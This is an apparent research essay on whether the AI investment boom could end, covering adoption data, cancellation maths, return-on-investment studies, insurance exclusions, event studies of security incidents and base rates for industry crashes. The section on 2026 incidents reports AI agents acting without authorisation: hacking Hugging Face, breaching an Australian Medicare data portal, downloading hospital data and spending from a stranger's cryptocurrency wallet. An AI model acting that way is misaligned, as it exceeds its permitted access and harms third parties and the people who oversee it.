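Estimates of the share of businesses that use AI range from about a quarter to nine in ten, mostly because they count different businesses. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares three of these estimates. The table updates two of them with October figures from *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Kharazian is the lead economist at Ramp, which can see what its customers buy because it provides their company payment cards and spending software.

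| Measure | Who it covers | Latest value | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey's survey | 1,719 people in 97 countries, over a third of them at companies with more than $1 billion of revenue | Nearly 90% say their organisation regularly uses AI somewhere (May–June 2026) | Small companies, and how far AI has spread within a large one |
| Ramp AI Index | More than 85,000 US businesses | 56.8% paid for AI (October 2026) | Free tools, and purchases made outside Ramp |
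| US Census Bureau's survey | A representative sample of US businesses | 24.6% used AI in the previous two weeks (September 21 to October 4, 2026) | How much they use it, and whether they pay |

These series can be compared over time only while the question stays the same, because a new wording could make it look as if users had lost belief in AI. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, notes that the Census figure jumped from about 10% to about 18% in November 2025, when the Bureau broadened its question from using AI to produce goods and services to using it in any business function. Between that change and October 2026, the share rose from 17.3% to 24.6%, but the Bureau has since reworded the question again.

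Ramp's index of business AI adoption has risen by 12 percentage points in a year. It stood at 44.8% in October 2025, according to Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025), and VentureBeat (2026) reported that it passed 50% in April. The St. Louis Fed's data website also covers the index (FRED Blog, *Which businesses are using AI technology?*, 2026).

There have been several false alarms. In June 2025, Mousicos (2025) reported in *New Data Reveals AI Adoption In Corporate Spaces Leveling Off* that Ramp's index had stopped rising after ten months of growth. Kharazian's article for Ramp, *Business AI adoption flatlines*, described a flat spell. In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo published a chart of Census data that seemed to show large companies using AI less. Willison (2026) updated the chart in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* and found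 that 40.7% of companies with at least 250 employees were using AI by October 2026. The broader survey question explains part of that increase, but use also rose steadily after the wording changed. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reported another slowdown in August 2026, but growth picked up again in the next two months.

### What cancellations would show

A slowdown in these figures isn't necessarily a sign of disillusionment, because the number of businesses left to sign up shrinks as more of them start paying. Cancellation rates would settle the question, but developers rarely publish them. The best public estimate comes from Ramp data in the 2025 State of AI Report. About 80% of the businesses that started paying for AI in 2024 were still paying a year later, up from about 50% for those that started in 2022. An 80% annual retention rate means roughly 2% cancel each month.

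About 55.8% of businesses in Ramp's index were paying for AI in September 2026. If 2% of them cancelled, the share would have dropped by 1.1 percentage points in October. It rose by 1 point instead, so new customers must have added about 2.1 points, which means that nearly 5% of the businesses that weren't paying began to. With both rates held constant, growth stops when as many businesses leave as join:

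final share = monthly sign-up rate / (monthly sign-up rate + monthly cancellation rate)

With rates of 4.8% and 2%, this comes to about 71%. The index could therefore level off at around 70% without any customer becoming less satisfied. The cancellation rate may have changed since 2024, so the exact level is uncertain.

Data on consumers are even scarcer. OpenAI said in February 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and about 50 million paying subscribers, but it doesn't regularly report how many cancel. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Frequency of use is a better measure of disillusionment than the number of people who have ever tried AI, which can never fall much.

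### Studies of disappointing results

The best-known evidence of disappointment is a 2025 report from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) project, whose researchers said that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. The claim shook confidence in the boom, according to *Bank of England warns of growing risk that AI bubble could burst* (2025). The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 business leaders and reviewed about 300 publicly announced AI projects.

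The 95% is a share of all the organisations studied, most of which never ran a pilot, so it is not the failure rate of pilot projects. Of these organisations, 60% had looked into AI tools built for a particular business task, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put such a tool into use with a measurable benefit. A quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot therefore succeeded. General chatbots were more widely adopted, by about 40% of organisations. The sample was small, and the researchers looked for benefits only about six months after the pilots.

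Later survey results vary widely with the question asked. In a Wharton School survey of about 800 senior managers in 2025, roughly three-quarters reported a positive return on generative AI. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of respondents credited AI with some increase in operating profit. Both surveys rely on managers' own judgment, and managers who chose to buy AI have a motive to think it worked.

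*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. 69% of their companies used AI, but about nine in ten executives said it had not affected productivity or employment over the past three years. The same executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Executives used AI for only about an hour and a half a week on average, so a large effect on their own work would have been surprising.

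Experiments can measure results without relying on people's opinions of them. In early 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, recruited 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 tasks on software they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, though they had expected to be 24% faster and afterwards believed they had been 20% faster. People can evidently be happy with a tool that slows them down, which is another reason not to measure its usefulness by asking them.

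METR's follow-up results, published in February 2026, suggested the opposite of the first trial. Programmers from that trial now took about 18% less time with AI, though the plausible range ran from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited programmers took about 4% less. Many participants had refused to do certain tasks without AI, so the trial probably left out the work where AI helped most, and METR decided to redesign the experiment. The 2025 result was probably sound for the models of that time, but it is no longer good evidence of how AI affects programmers' speed.

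In a 2025 survey by S&P Global, 42% of companies had dropped most of their AI projects, up from 17% the year before. But the share of projects dropped can rise while use grows. A company that drops 12 of 20 projects has eight left, more than the three left at a company that drops two of five, despite its higher failure rate.

### Why disappointed customers keep paying

Complaints about value became common in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described corporate "sticker shock" in June and cited Bain, which surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and concluded that "the value didn't arrive". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called concern about costs the fairest criticism of AI so far. Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* reports that Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, and that its president found it hard to link the spending to anything customers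 valued. Yet Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the following quarter.

A product can be disappointing and still be worth its price. Suppose a company expects AI to save $100 a month for each employee, but it saves only $30. If the company spends $16.32 per employee per month, the median in Ramp's data, it still has a good reason to renew.

This reasoning is weaker for the customers who matter most to developers. The top 1% of businesses spend a median of $10,200 per employee per month, or about $122,000 a year, which is as much as many employees earn. They also supply about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses, according to Kharazian. If they cut their spending by a quarter, that revenue would fall by 20%, and all the other businesses together would have to double their spending to replace it.

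The top spenders are mostly technology, finance and technical companies backed by venture capital, so they could well cut back at the same time. Disappointment among a few large funders was enough to cause the AI downturn of the 1970s.

Fortune (2026) reported that the top 1% of spenders had cut their AI spending per employee by nearly 10% in August, but the cut doesn't seem to have lasted. By October their median was well above the $7,400 that Ramp had reported for July, although the comparison is imperfect because the top 1% may include different businesses each month.

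When prices fall, a developer's revenue can also stop growing even as its customers use more AI. Developers charge many businesses by the token, a piece of text that is usually shorter than a word. In October the average price of a token fell by 21%, while businesses' spending on tokens rose by 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic. If both companies' prices fell by the average, businesses bought over a quarter more tokens from each and paid almost the same for them.

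### Gartner's hype cycle

People who expect disillusionment often cite the hype cycle, a curve that Gartner has published since 1995. It describes how expectations of a new technology change over time:

1. A breakthrough attracts attention.
2. Expectations rise to an unrealistic peak.
3. Results disappoint, and interest falls into the "trough of disillusionment".
4. Users gradually learn what the technology is good for.
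5. The technology becomes widely used and productive.

Gartner places each technology on its Hype Cycle curve and estimates how many years it will take to reach the last stage. The height of the curve has no unit, so nobody outside Gartner can check whether a technology has entered the "trough of disillusionment".

Few technologies have followed the whole path. In 2016 the investor Michael Mullany reviewed the more than 200 technologies that had appeared on Gartner's yearly chart of emerging technologies. About 50 appeared only once, and just a handful moved through the stages roughly as the curve predicts. *The Economist* estimated in 2024 that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through disappointment to wide use. It also found that about six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover, so the curve is a poor basis for predicting either disappointment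 or recovery.

Generative AI has fit Gartner's hype cycle poorly so far. Gartner placed it at the "peak of inflated expectations" in 2023 and in the "trough of disillusionment" by the summer of 2025. Since then, businesses have bought much more of it, and the hyperscalers have greatly increased their capital expenditure. If the curve describes expectations rather than sales, as Gartner could argue, then it doesn't forecast sales or capital expenditure, which are what investors most need to know.

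The research firm Forrester made a similar forecast. Its analyst Sudha Maheshwari wrote that "in 2026, AI will lose its sheen", as quoted by CJME, a Canadian radio station. Companies have questioned the cost of AI, as she predicted, but so far they have not bought less of it.

### When a new model disappoints

A weak new model can lower share prices before any customer leaves, because the prices depend on what investors expect later models to do. Suppose that before a developer releases a new model, investors think there is a 50% chance that the model after it will be able to do most legal work. They expect revenue of $300 billion in 2030 if it can and $150 billion if it can't, which averages $225 billion. If the new model disappoints them and they lower the chance to 20%, the average falls to $180 billion. The developer's value could drop by about 20% on the day of the release.

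Something like this happened on a small scale in August 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users, Altman said that investors were overexcited about AI, and news of the MIT report spread. On August 19, Nvidia's shares fell 3.5% and the software company Palantir's fell more than 9%. In October, the share of businesses paying OpenAI was slightly below its August level, but many more were paying Anthropic, and Nvidia's shares had reached new highs. The disappointment seems to have moved some customers from one developer to another without reducing the total.

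Customers can also reject a good model because of its price. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI thesis* calls Anthropic's Fable 5 the best model on the market, but a month after its release, the model made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of what they spent on them. Those figures imply that it cost about twice as much per token as Anthropic's other models. Ramp concluded that businesses had reached a limit on what they would pay for better performance. If so, developers can't rely on each new model to bring in much more money, even when it impresses users. However, the data covered only the first month, and large companies often test a model for longer before switching.

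According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model was at least partly why the company's revenue stopped growing in October and November. If so, a disappointing release can affect sales within a few months. But one such release is weak evidence about the whole industry. Disappointing releases from two or three leading developers in a row would be much more worrying.

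### A limit for paid use

A reasonable test would use Ramp's data to warn that capital expenditure will fall within 24 months. It would give the warning if, for three months in a row, either the share of businesses paying for AI was at least 5% below its highest month or businesses' total spending on AI was at least 10% below its highest month. If October's 56.8% turned out to be the peak, the limit for the share of businesses would be just under 54%.

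The second condition is necessary because so much of the money comes from so few customers. If the top 1% cut their spending by a quarter, the share of businesses that pay for AI might not change. Spending can also fall because prices fall, so it helps to check the number of tokens bought as well. If businesses are buying more tokens for less money, they aren't disillusioned, but developers will still have trouble paying for their data centers.

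Requiring three months should prevent most false alarms. The flat spells of 2025 would not have met the first condition, because the share of paying businesses stalled without falling much. Holidays could also cause a brief drop. Kharazian (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that only 6.3% of businesses' weekly AI use falls on a Sunday, about the same as for ordinary card payments. So most of it still depends on employees being at work, and fewer of them are in late December.

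Waiting delays the warning. If cancellations doubled to 4% a month and the sign-up rate halved to 2.4%, the share of businesses paying would drop from 56.8% to about 53.3% in three months, and the warning would come two months after that. Ramp publishes its figures within about two weeks of the end of the month, so they would often still arrive before developers' quarterly accounts.

Ramp's customers aren't typical of American businesses, and the share paying for AI could fall just because Ramp signed up many companies that had never paid for it. A fall in the Census survey's figure at the same time would make that explanation less likely. In October 2026 both the share of businesses paying and their total spending were at new highs, so neither condition was close to being met. Ramp has never recorded a long decline in AI use, so nobody knows how well these limits would detect one.

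## Measuring the effect of security incidents

Customers who are happy with AI may stop using it after an accident or attack, or because a government has ordered a product off the market. Most such incidents have so far cost AI developers very little, but people often expect one to end the boom because they are sudden and get a lot of press coverage.

### Three kinds of incident

**Attacks that use AI** usually harm victims outside the AI industry, such as banks or hospitals. A developer loses revenue only if customers or governments blame its model, and the victims may then buy more AI to defend themselves.

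**Failures of AI agents** happen when a program that carries out tasks on its own does something nobody authorised. These failures threaten AI revenue more directly, because a business that can't trust an agent with its accounts will spend less on agents.

**Breaches of AI companies** expose customers' data or the models themselves. In January 2025, for example, security researchers found that DeepSeek had left a database of users' chats open to anyone on the internet. Customers may leave after a breach, and a thief who copied a model could sell access to it for less than the developer charges.

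Some incidents belong to two groups. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. This was both an agent failure and a breach of an AI company.

### How an incident could reduce investment

A security incident reduces revenue fastest when customers leave, especially customers who pay only for what they use. Lawsuits take years, but a small company can run out of money long before a verdict.

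Insurers can reduce demand for AI even among businesses that have had no incident. Most businesses carry general liability insurance, which pays when they harm somebody else. ISO, which writes standard wording for American insurers, has produced an exclusion for generative AI. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that the exclusion was on thousands of policies by September 2026. A month earlier, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) had reported 2,369 records of such exclusions in force and no state-approved product to replace the lost cover.

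Suppose an AI tool earns a small firm $100,000 a year and has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $5 million claim. The expected loss is $50,000 a year, so on average the firm gains $50,000 a year by using the tool. If insurance costs $70,000 a year, the firm can buy it and still gain $30,000. But if no insurer will cover the tool, one claim could bankrupt the firm, and its owner might sensibly stop using it.

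There is little sign that many owners have done so. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions are spreading but that most brokers' clients haven't checked their policies. Many other policies don't mention AI, which leaves claims open to dispute (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). In October, John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). That month, the share of American businesses paying for AI reached a new high in Ramp's data.

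Exclusions may also just shift coverage to other policies. ISO introduced a similar exclusion for data breaches in 2014, and businesses now buy separate cyber insurance.

Governments can delay a product or order a developer to withdraw it. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary government vetting of the most advanced models for up to a month before release, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). At a discount rate of 9%, receiving all future income a month late lowers a company's value by only about 0.7%, so delays of that length would do little damage, though a long ban could do a great deal.

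General Motors' exit from driverless taxis is an example of a lasting withdrawal. In October 2023 a car run by its subsidiary Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the business after spending more than $10 billion on it. The accident helped to end General Motors' investment but not the whole industry's, as Cruise's rival Waymo kept expanding.

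### The event study

Economists estimate what an incident cost shareholders with an event study, which compares a share's return around the news with the return they would otherwise have expected:

1. Find the first trading day on which investors could react to the news.
2. Use an earlier period, often about 250 trading days, to estimate how the share normally moves with the market.
3. Calculate the return that this normal link predicts for the day of the news.
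4. Subtract it from the actual return. The remainder is the abnormal return.
5. Add up the abnormal returns over a short window, often from the day before the news to the day after.
6. Compare the total with the share's ordinary unexplained movements.

As a formula:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β is the percentage the share usually moves when the market moves 1%, and α is its usual return on a day when the market is flat, normally close to zero. If α is zero and β is 1.2, the expected return when the market falls 1% is −1.2%. If the share falls 4% that day, its abnormal return is −2.8%.

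An unexplained move of 2.8% may still be chance. If the share's unexplained daily moves have a standard deviation (roughly their typical size) of 2%, moves of at least 2.8%, up or down, happen on about 16% of ordinary days. Researchers usually want a result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, which here requires a move of about 3.9%.

Averaging over many incidents reveals effects too small to detect after a single one. *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, 2025) covers 776 reports of cyber-attacks on American companies between 2012 and 2022. The average abnormal return over three days was a fall of 0.30%, and the standard deviation was 3.8%. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of 776 gives a standard error of about 0.14 percentage points, so the average fall is unlikely to be chance.

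### Why overlapping news spoils the result

An event study attributes every unusual share price movement in the window to the incident. If a company discloses a breach and poor sales on the same day, the method can't divide the fall in its share price between them. Researchers therefore discard incidents that coincide with other important news about the company.

Measuring an incident's effect on share prices also requires the date when investors could first react to it. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website on June 18, 2026, but the public didn't learn of it until September 23, so a study that used the June date would miss any reaction to the news. When Anthropic withdrew two models on the evening of Friday, June 12, investors in American shares couldn't react until Monday.

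News about one company can move its rivals' share prices and distort comparisons between them. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) gives the example of bad news about the chipmaker Intel that lifts the shares of its competitor AMD. If a researcher compares Intel with an index that includes AMD, the news raises the index too, which makes Intel's fall look larger than it was.

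With AI companies, the error is more likely to be an underestimate, because they make up about half the value of the S&P 500. Suppose an incident lowers every AI share by 4% and affects nothing else. The index falls by 2%, so the expected fall for an AI share with a β of 1.2 is 2.4%. Its abnormal return is then only −1.6%, although the incident caused the whole 4% fall. Comparing AI shares with those of companies outside the industry gives a better measure of harm to the industry.

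A comparison group of unaffected companies can help show whether something other than the event caused a change. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) studied how 31 companies' shares reacted to news about the abilities of AI agents in February 2026. Trading volume rose sharply at companies that sell technology services, but it rose almost as much in the comparison group, so the news probably wasn't the main reason.

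Even a clean result measures only what investors expect an incident to cost. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) adds that event studies miss breaches that companies never announce and work only for companies with publicly traded shares. OpenAI's shares are not publicly traded, and Anthropic's were not until November 2026.

A researcher can instead look at listed companies that own part of a developer, but the effect on their shares is diluted. If the stake makes up 5% of the owner's value, a 20% fall in the developer's value should lower the owner's share price by only 1%. A researcher can also choose shares using *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), which estimates how closely each one follows a measure of AI use. The shares that follow it most closely also react more favourably when leading developers release models, so they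 may be worth watching after an incident too.

### Share prices after data breaches

Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali found an average abnormal return of −0.15% on the day of the news and −0.30% over three days. Over 21 days, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. They estimated the average first-day loss at $309 million by multiplying the 0.15% fall by the companies' average value of $206 billion. A few giant companies raise that average value, so the typical loss was much smaller.

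Companies reporting their first attack lost 0.79% over three days, compared with 0.14% for repeat victims. The gap fits the idea that investors react to surprises, although it is barely large enough to be convincing. The paper also concludes that severe attacks do more damage, but only 18 of the 776 attacks were severe, and the companies that suffered them did slightly better over three days than the others.

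Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, doubt that security incidents have a general effect on share prices. They examined 167 incidents at 73 North American companies and found that share prices fell by an average of about 0.8% over three days. But shares become more volatile around an incident, and companies' unexplained price movements can be correlated, so ordinary tests overstate how certain the average is. When they corrected for both, the fall was no longer statistically significant.

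Data theft seems to matter more than other kinds of attack. Maréchal and colleagues put the loss after data breaches at about 1.3%, although the evidence for that figure is only moderately strong. According to *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024), Katherine Campbell and colleagues similarly found in 2003 that shares fell significantly after breaches of confidential data but not after other breaches.

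Newer disclosure rules should make the effect easier to measure, because companies have less freedom to keep incidents quiet. Since December 2023, American listed companies have had to report serious cyber incidents promptly. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incident Disclosures* (Block, 2025) found that shares fell on average after these reports, and that smaller companies did worse.

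Only a few event studies cover AI failures. *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) examined 120 AI failures at listed companies and found that share prices fell, with larger drops at small companies and in recent years. Inaccurate results caused the largest drops, followed by problems with safety, privacy and fairness.

*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports a much larger average short-term loss of 21%. That average covers only five American companies, so one or two very large losses could account for most of it. The loss for the rest of the financial industry was 0.13%.

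These studies give little reason to expect an ordinary breach to end the boom. Even the 1.3% loss after a data breach is tiny compared with the 40% drawdown that would count as the end of the boom in share prices. But the samples include nothing comparable to a disaster that would lead governments to ban the leading AI models.

### What happened after the incidents of 2026

OpenAI's agents caused most of the year's publicity. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had disclosed 19 cases of misbehaviour by October 16, most of them from May or June. In one case, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital data from a government website without permission. In another, an agent spent money from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet.

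Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, rebuked OpenAI for taking too long to reveal the breach of a data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme (Associated Press, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke*, 2026). After OpenAI apologised, Albanese called the company constructive and open and said Australia still wanted AI's benefits (Xinhua, *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system*, 2026).

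OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations and was spending more than $500,000 a day to search its records for further cases, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* (2026). That spending comes to about $46 million a quarter, or less than 0.4% of revenue.

OpenAI's revenue still grew quickly in the third quarter, when the Hugging Face hack was already public. The stall in October and November came after the news about Medicare, but reports linked it to the disappointing new model. There is no good evidence that the security incidents caused the stall, though they may also have put off some customers.

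The forced withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was the most direct government intervention. On June 12 the Commerce Department, without specifying its security concerns, ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic took both offline and restored them on July 1. Its revenue still grew quickly in both the second and third quarters.

The withdrawal can't have cost Anthropic much. Fable 5 had been widely available for less than a week, and Ramp later found that it made up 11.4% of what businesses spent on Anthropic's models. Even assuming that it would have earned that share from the start and that no customer switched to an older Anthropic model, losing it for 19 days would have cost about 2.4% of a quarter's revenue, or $280 million.

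A longer ban could be much more harmful. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that government actions could cost it revenue and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). AFP's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026) reports that the company also lists AI systems acting on their own among the risks for investors.

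**The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas** concern possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported in October that the agency had demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic warned that the investigation could be expensive and force it to change its models. Investors still bought Anthropic's shares when it went public in November, and the price then rose, though they might have paid more without the investigation.

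**The Binance theft** involved far more money. In late October hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The hackers took over one of Binance's AI tools during the theft. Binance is a private company, so it has no share price to examine, and the theft had no visible effect on AI revenue. Investment also continued, with SpaceX borrowing heavily for chips in November.

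**Character.AI**, which offers companion chatbots, is the one clear case of investors losing nearly everything. The company had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, and it announced its bankruptcy on October 12. In December a buyer bid just over $32 million for its platform, about 3% of the more than $1 billion the company was once worth. The company also had other problems, since its founders had left for Google in 2024 and it had barred minors from open-ended chats in late 2025. The platform is to keep running, and no other large developer seems to have lost revenue because of the bankruptcy.

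No event study could separate the effects of several of these events, because they happened within the same few days. Character.AI went bankrupt on Monday, October 12, and investors sold CoreWeave's bonds heavily on Tuesday and Wednesday. High inflation figures were also released on Wednesday, and Forlini reported OpenAI's new cases on Friday. News of the subpoenas came at about the same time. Chip shares had begun to fall before any of these events.

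### Whether accidents ended earlier booms

Accidents are often remembered as the end of a boom that was already over, so the dates matter here too:

| Accident | Before it | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | American reactor orders had fallen from about 40 in 1973 to 2 in 1978 | No new orders for almost three decades |
| Mt. Gox, February 2014 | Bitcoin had fallen about 30% in two months | It fell by about another three-quarters in a year |
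| FTX, November 2022 | Bitcoin had fallen about 70% in a year | It fell by about another quarter in two weeks, then more than doubled in a year |

Three Mile Island was a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania where a reactor partly melted down. Before the accident, utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors and had cancelled dozens of earlier orders, because electricity demand had been growing more slowly since the 1973 oil crisis and construction costs and interest rates had risen.

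The accident still seems to have worsened a decline in reactor orders that had already begun. Regulators paused new licences for about a year, and stricter rules made unfinished reactors more expensive. Without the accident, orders might have recovered when interest rates fell. However, American utilities still opened about 50 more reactors, and France kept building its own, so the accident alone didn't make nuclear power impossible.

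**Mt. Gox**, a Tokyo exchange that had once handled most bitcoin trading, stopped withdrawals in February 2014 and then went bankrupt with about 850,000 bitcoins missing. The price had first dropped in December 2013, when China barred its banks from dealing in bitcoin, so the ban better explains the start of the decline. Mt. Gox is still the best candidate of the three for an accident that ended a boom, because its failure came only two months after the peak.

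FTX, another exchange, collapsed because it had secretly lent its customers' money to a related trading firm. Falling cryptocurrency prices helped to expose the fraud, so the market decline was at least as much a cause of the incident as an effect of it. A downturn in AI could also lead to incidents, since a developer that is short of cash may spend less on security or hide its losses.

### Why incidents might help the largest companies

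Some incidents could increase investment, because frightened customers spend more on security and prefer established suppliers. New rules also tend to cost small companies proportionally more. A safety programme costing $100 million a year would take 0.2% of revenue at a company with $50 billion in sales, but all of it at a company with $100 million. This is consistent with the event studies by Block and by Song and colleagues, which both found that small companies' shares fell more.

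In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers. CrowdStrike's shares fell 11% that day and kept falling for weeks. But the company retained about 97% of its subscription revenue from existing customers, who would have found switching difficult, and by February 2025 its shares had passed their previous peak.

This is a good reason to expect the large AI developers to survive most incidents. But extra security spending won't necessarily pay for AI data centers, and a customer with a fixed budget may take the money from its AI spending. The June withdrawal affected one of the largest developers, and because the industry depends on very few of them, a failure that their size couldn't protect them from would do more harm.

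### Better measures than a count of incidents

The number of recorded incidents depends heavily on who counts them. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) combined three databases and found 9,001 incidents since 2016, about two-thirds of them from a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. That monitor groups news reports automatically. In October 2026, its web page listed about 18,500 incidents and hazards. According to the page, incidents had fallen as a share of all AI news, though they seemed to be getting more attention.

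The AI Incident Database added 148 entries from May to July 2026. *AI Incident Roundup*, by the database's editor (Atherton, 2026), warns that groups of similar entries partly reflect what the staff chose to research. For example, one group exists because the editor looked for older cases in Kosovo. A scam involving a fake picture of a lost puppy counts as one incident, as would a breach of a national health service.

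Costs would be more useful, but no organisation tracks them consistently, as Alfi and Cone (2026), in *Mapping the unknown*, point out. An outsider can still estimate several things that matter more than the count:

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Revenue lost to a withdrawal | The product's share of revenue × the share of the quarter it was unavailable |
| Direct cost | Spending on investigations, fines and settlements as a share of revenue |
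| Lost customers | The cancellation rate of affected customers minus that of similar unaffected ones |
| Delay in discovery | The median number of days between an incident and its discovery |
| Cost of insurance | The yearly price of $1 million of AI cover |
| Harm to share prices | The average abnormal return of exposed companies over three days, and again over 60 |

A recent fall in incidents may not be real, because companies can take months to discover them. OpenAI learned of three of its June cases only in August or September, so a month with few reported incidents may be one that the company hasn't finished checking. The 60-day return shows whether a drop in share prices lasted, but it is more likely than a shorter-term return to be distorted by other news.

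Suppose security incidents, or governments' responses to them, took models off the market for at least 90 days, and those models had brought in at least 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue. It would be reasonable to treat this as a warning that capital expenditure will fall within 24 months. The two companies' combined revenue was on course to grow by about 11% in the fourth quarter of 2026, so losing 10% would cancel most of a quarter's growth.

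The June withdrawal lasted 19 days and cost the two developers at most about 1.4% of their combined revenue for the quarter, so it was far from the limit. The test would miss an incident that drove customers away without a withdrawal. Those losses should appear in the data on revenue and paid use, though probably a few months later.

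## Combining the indicators and allowing for false alarms

A forecaster should start with the base rate, the share of similar past cases that ended in a crash, and revise that estimate when a warning appears. The size of the revision depends on how likely a crash was beforehand and how often the same warning appears when no crash follows.

### How often steep price rises end in a crash

*Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) provides the best base rates for share prices. It covers every case between 1928 and 2012 in which an American industry's shares at least doubled in two years and beat the whole market by at least 100 percentage points. It defines a crash as a 40% fall from any peak within the next two years, and 21 of the 40 cases met that definition.

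Crashes were more common after larger rises. The table keeps the same definition of a crash but varies the size of the rise. The industry had to reach that size both in its total return and in its return above the market's.

| Rise over two years | Cases | Crashed within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Any industry at any time | – | 14% |
| At least 50% | 168 | 20% |
| At least 75% | 77 | 36% |
| At least 100% | 40 | 53% |
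| At least 125% | 21 | 76% |
| At least 150% | 15 | 80% |

In other countries, half of the 107 industries that doubled later crashed. Crashes were more common there in general (24%), so a doubling was a weaker warning sign.

A high chance of a crash did not make these shares a bad investment on average. Over two years, the 19 American industries that did not crash gained another 46% and the 21 that crashed lost 42%, so the average for all 40 was about zero. The industries that crashed had first risen by another 30% on average, and peaked six months after they met the definition. Computer hardware met it in March 1999 and then more than doubled over 17 months.

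Greenwood and colleagues also compared the two groups at the moment when each industry first qualified:

| Feature | Crashed | Did not crash |
|---|---|---|
| Companies whose share count grew by 5% or more in a year | 34% | 22% |
| Part of the two-year gain that came in the second year | 123 points | 91 points |
| Change in volatility rank over the past year | Up 9 points | Down 3 points |
| Market's price relative to ten years of average earnings | 25 | 19 |
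| Rank for how often the shares changed hands | 67th percentile | 70th percentile |

Crashes were also more likely when shares in an industry's newer companies had risen the most. Heavy trading did not help predict crashes, because it was common both in industries that crashed and in those that didn't. Sales growth did not help either, because nearly all of the 40 industries had fast-growing sales. This weakens the argument that AI shares are safe because revenue is growing quickly.

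The share-count measure is easy to misapply to AI. Alphabet's record share sale would not count, because it added much less than 5% to the number of shares, but a wave of sales by smaller companies would.

These results rest on few independent cases. The 21 crashes fall into about eight periods, and five of the crashes belong to 1999–2000. With eleven features and 40 cases, some differences will also appear by chance. Greenwood and colleagues corrected for this and kept six features, but only the speed of the recent rise passed the strictest test.

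The base rate of crashes also depends on how broadly one defines the market. 虎嗅网's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026) tracked private investment in separate AI themes, such as computer vision and self-driving cars. Funding for a theme fell by more than half in 14 of 84 yearly comparisons, or 17%. But private investment in AI as a whole had its largest annual fall since 2013 in 2022, when it dropped 22%. Investors mostly moved their money from one theme to another. Moving it may be harder now that so much is invested in a few developers and their data centers.

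### How much one warning should change the estimate

Suppose the chance of a crash is 20%, the rate that followed rises of at least 50%. A warning signal appears before 70% of crashes, but also in 35% of the periods without one. In 100 such periods:

1. There are 20 crashes, and the signal appears before 14 of them.
2. There are 80 periods without a crash, and the signal appears in 28 of them.
3. The signal therefore appears 42 times, and a crash follows 14 times, or 33%.

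The signal appears before 70% of crashes but also in 35% of quiet periods, and two out of three warnings are false. Its usefulness depends on the ratio of 70% to 35%. A signal that appeared before every crash and in every quiet period would have a ratio of one and would not help investors predict a crash.

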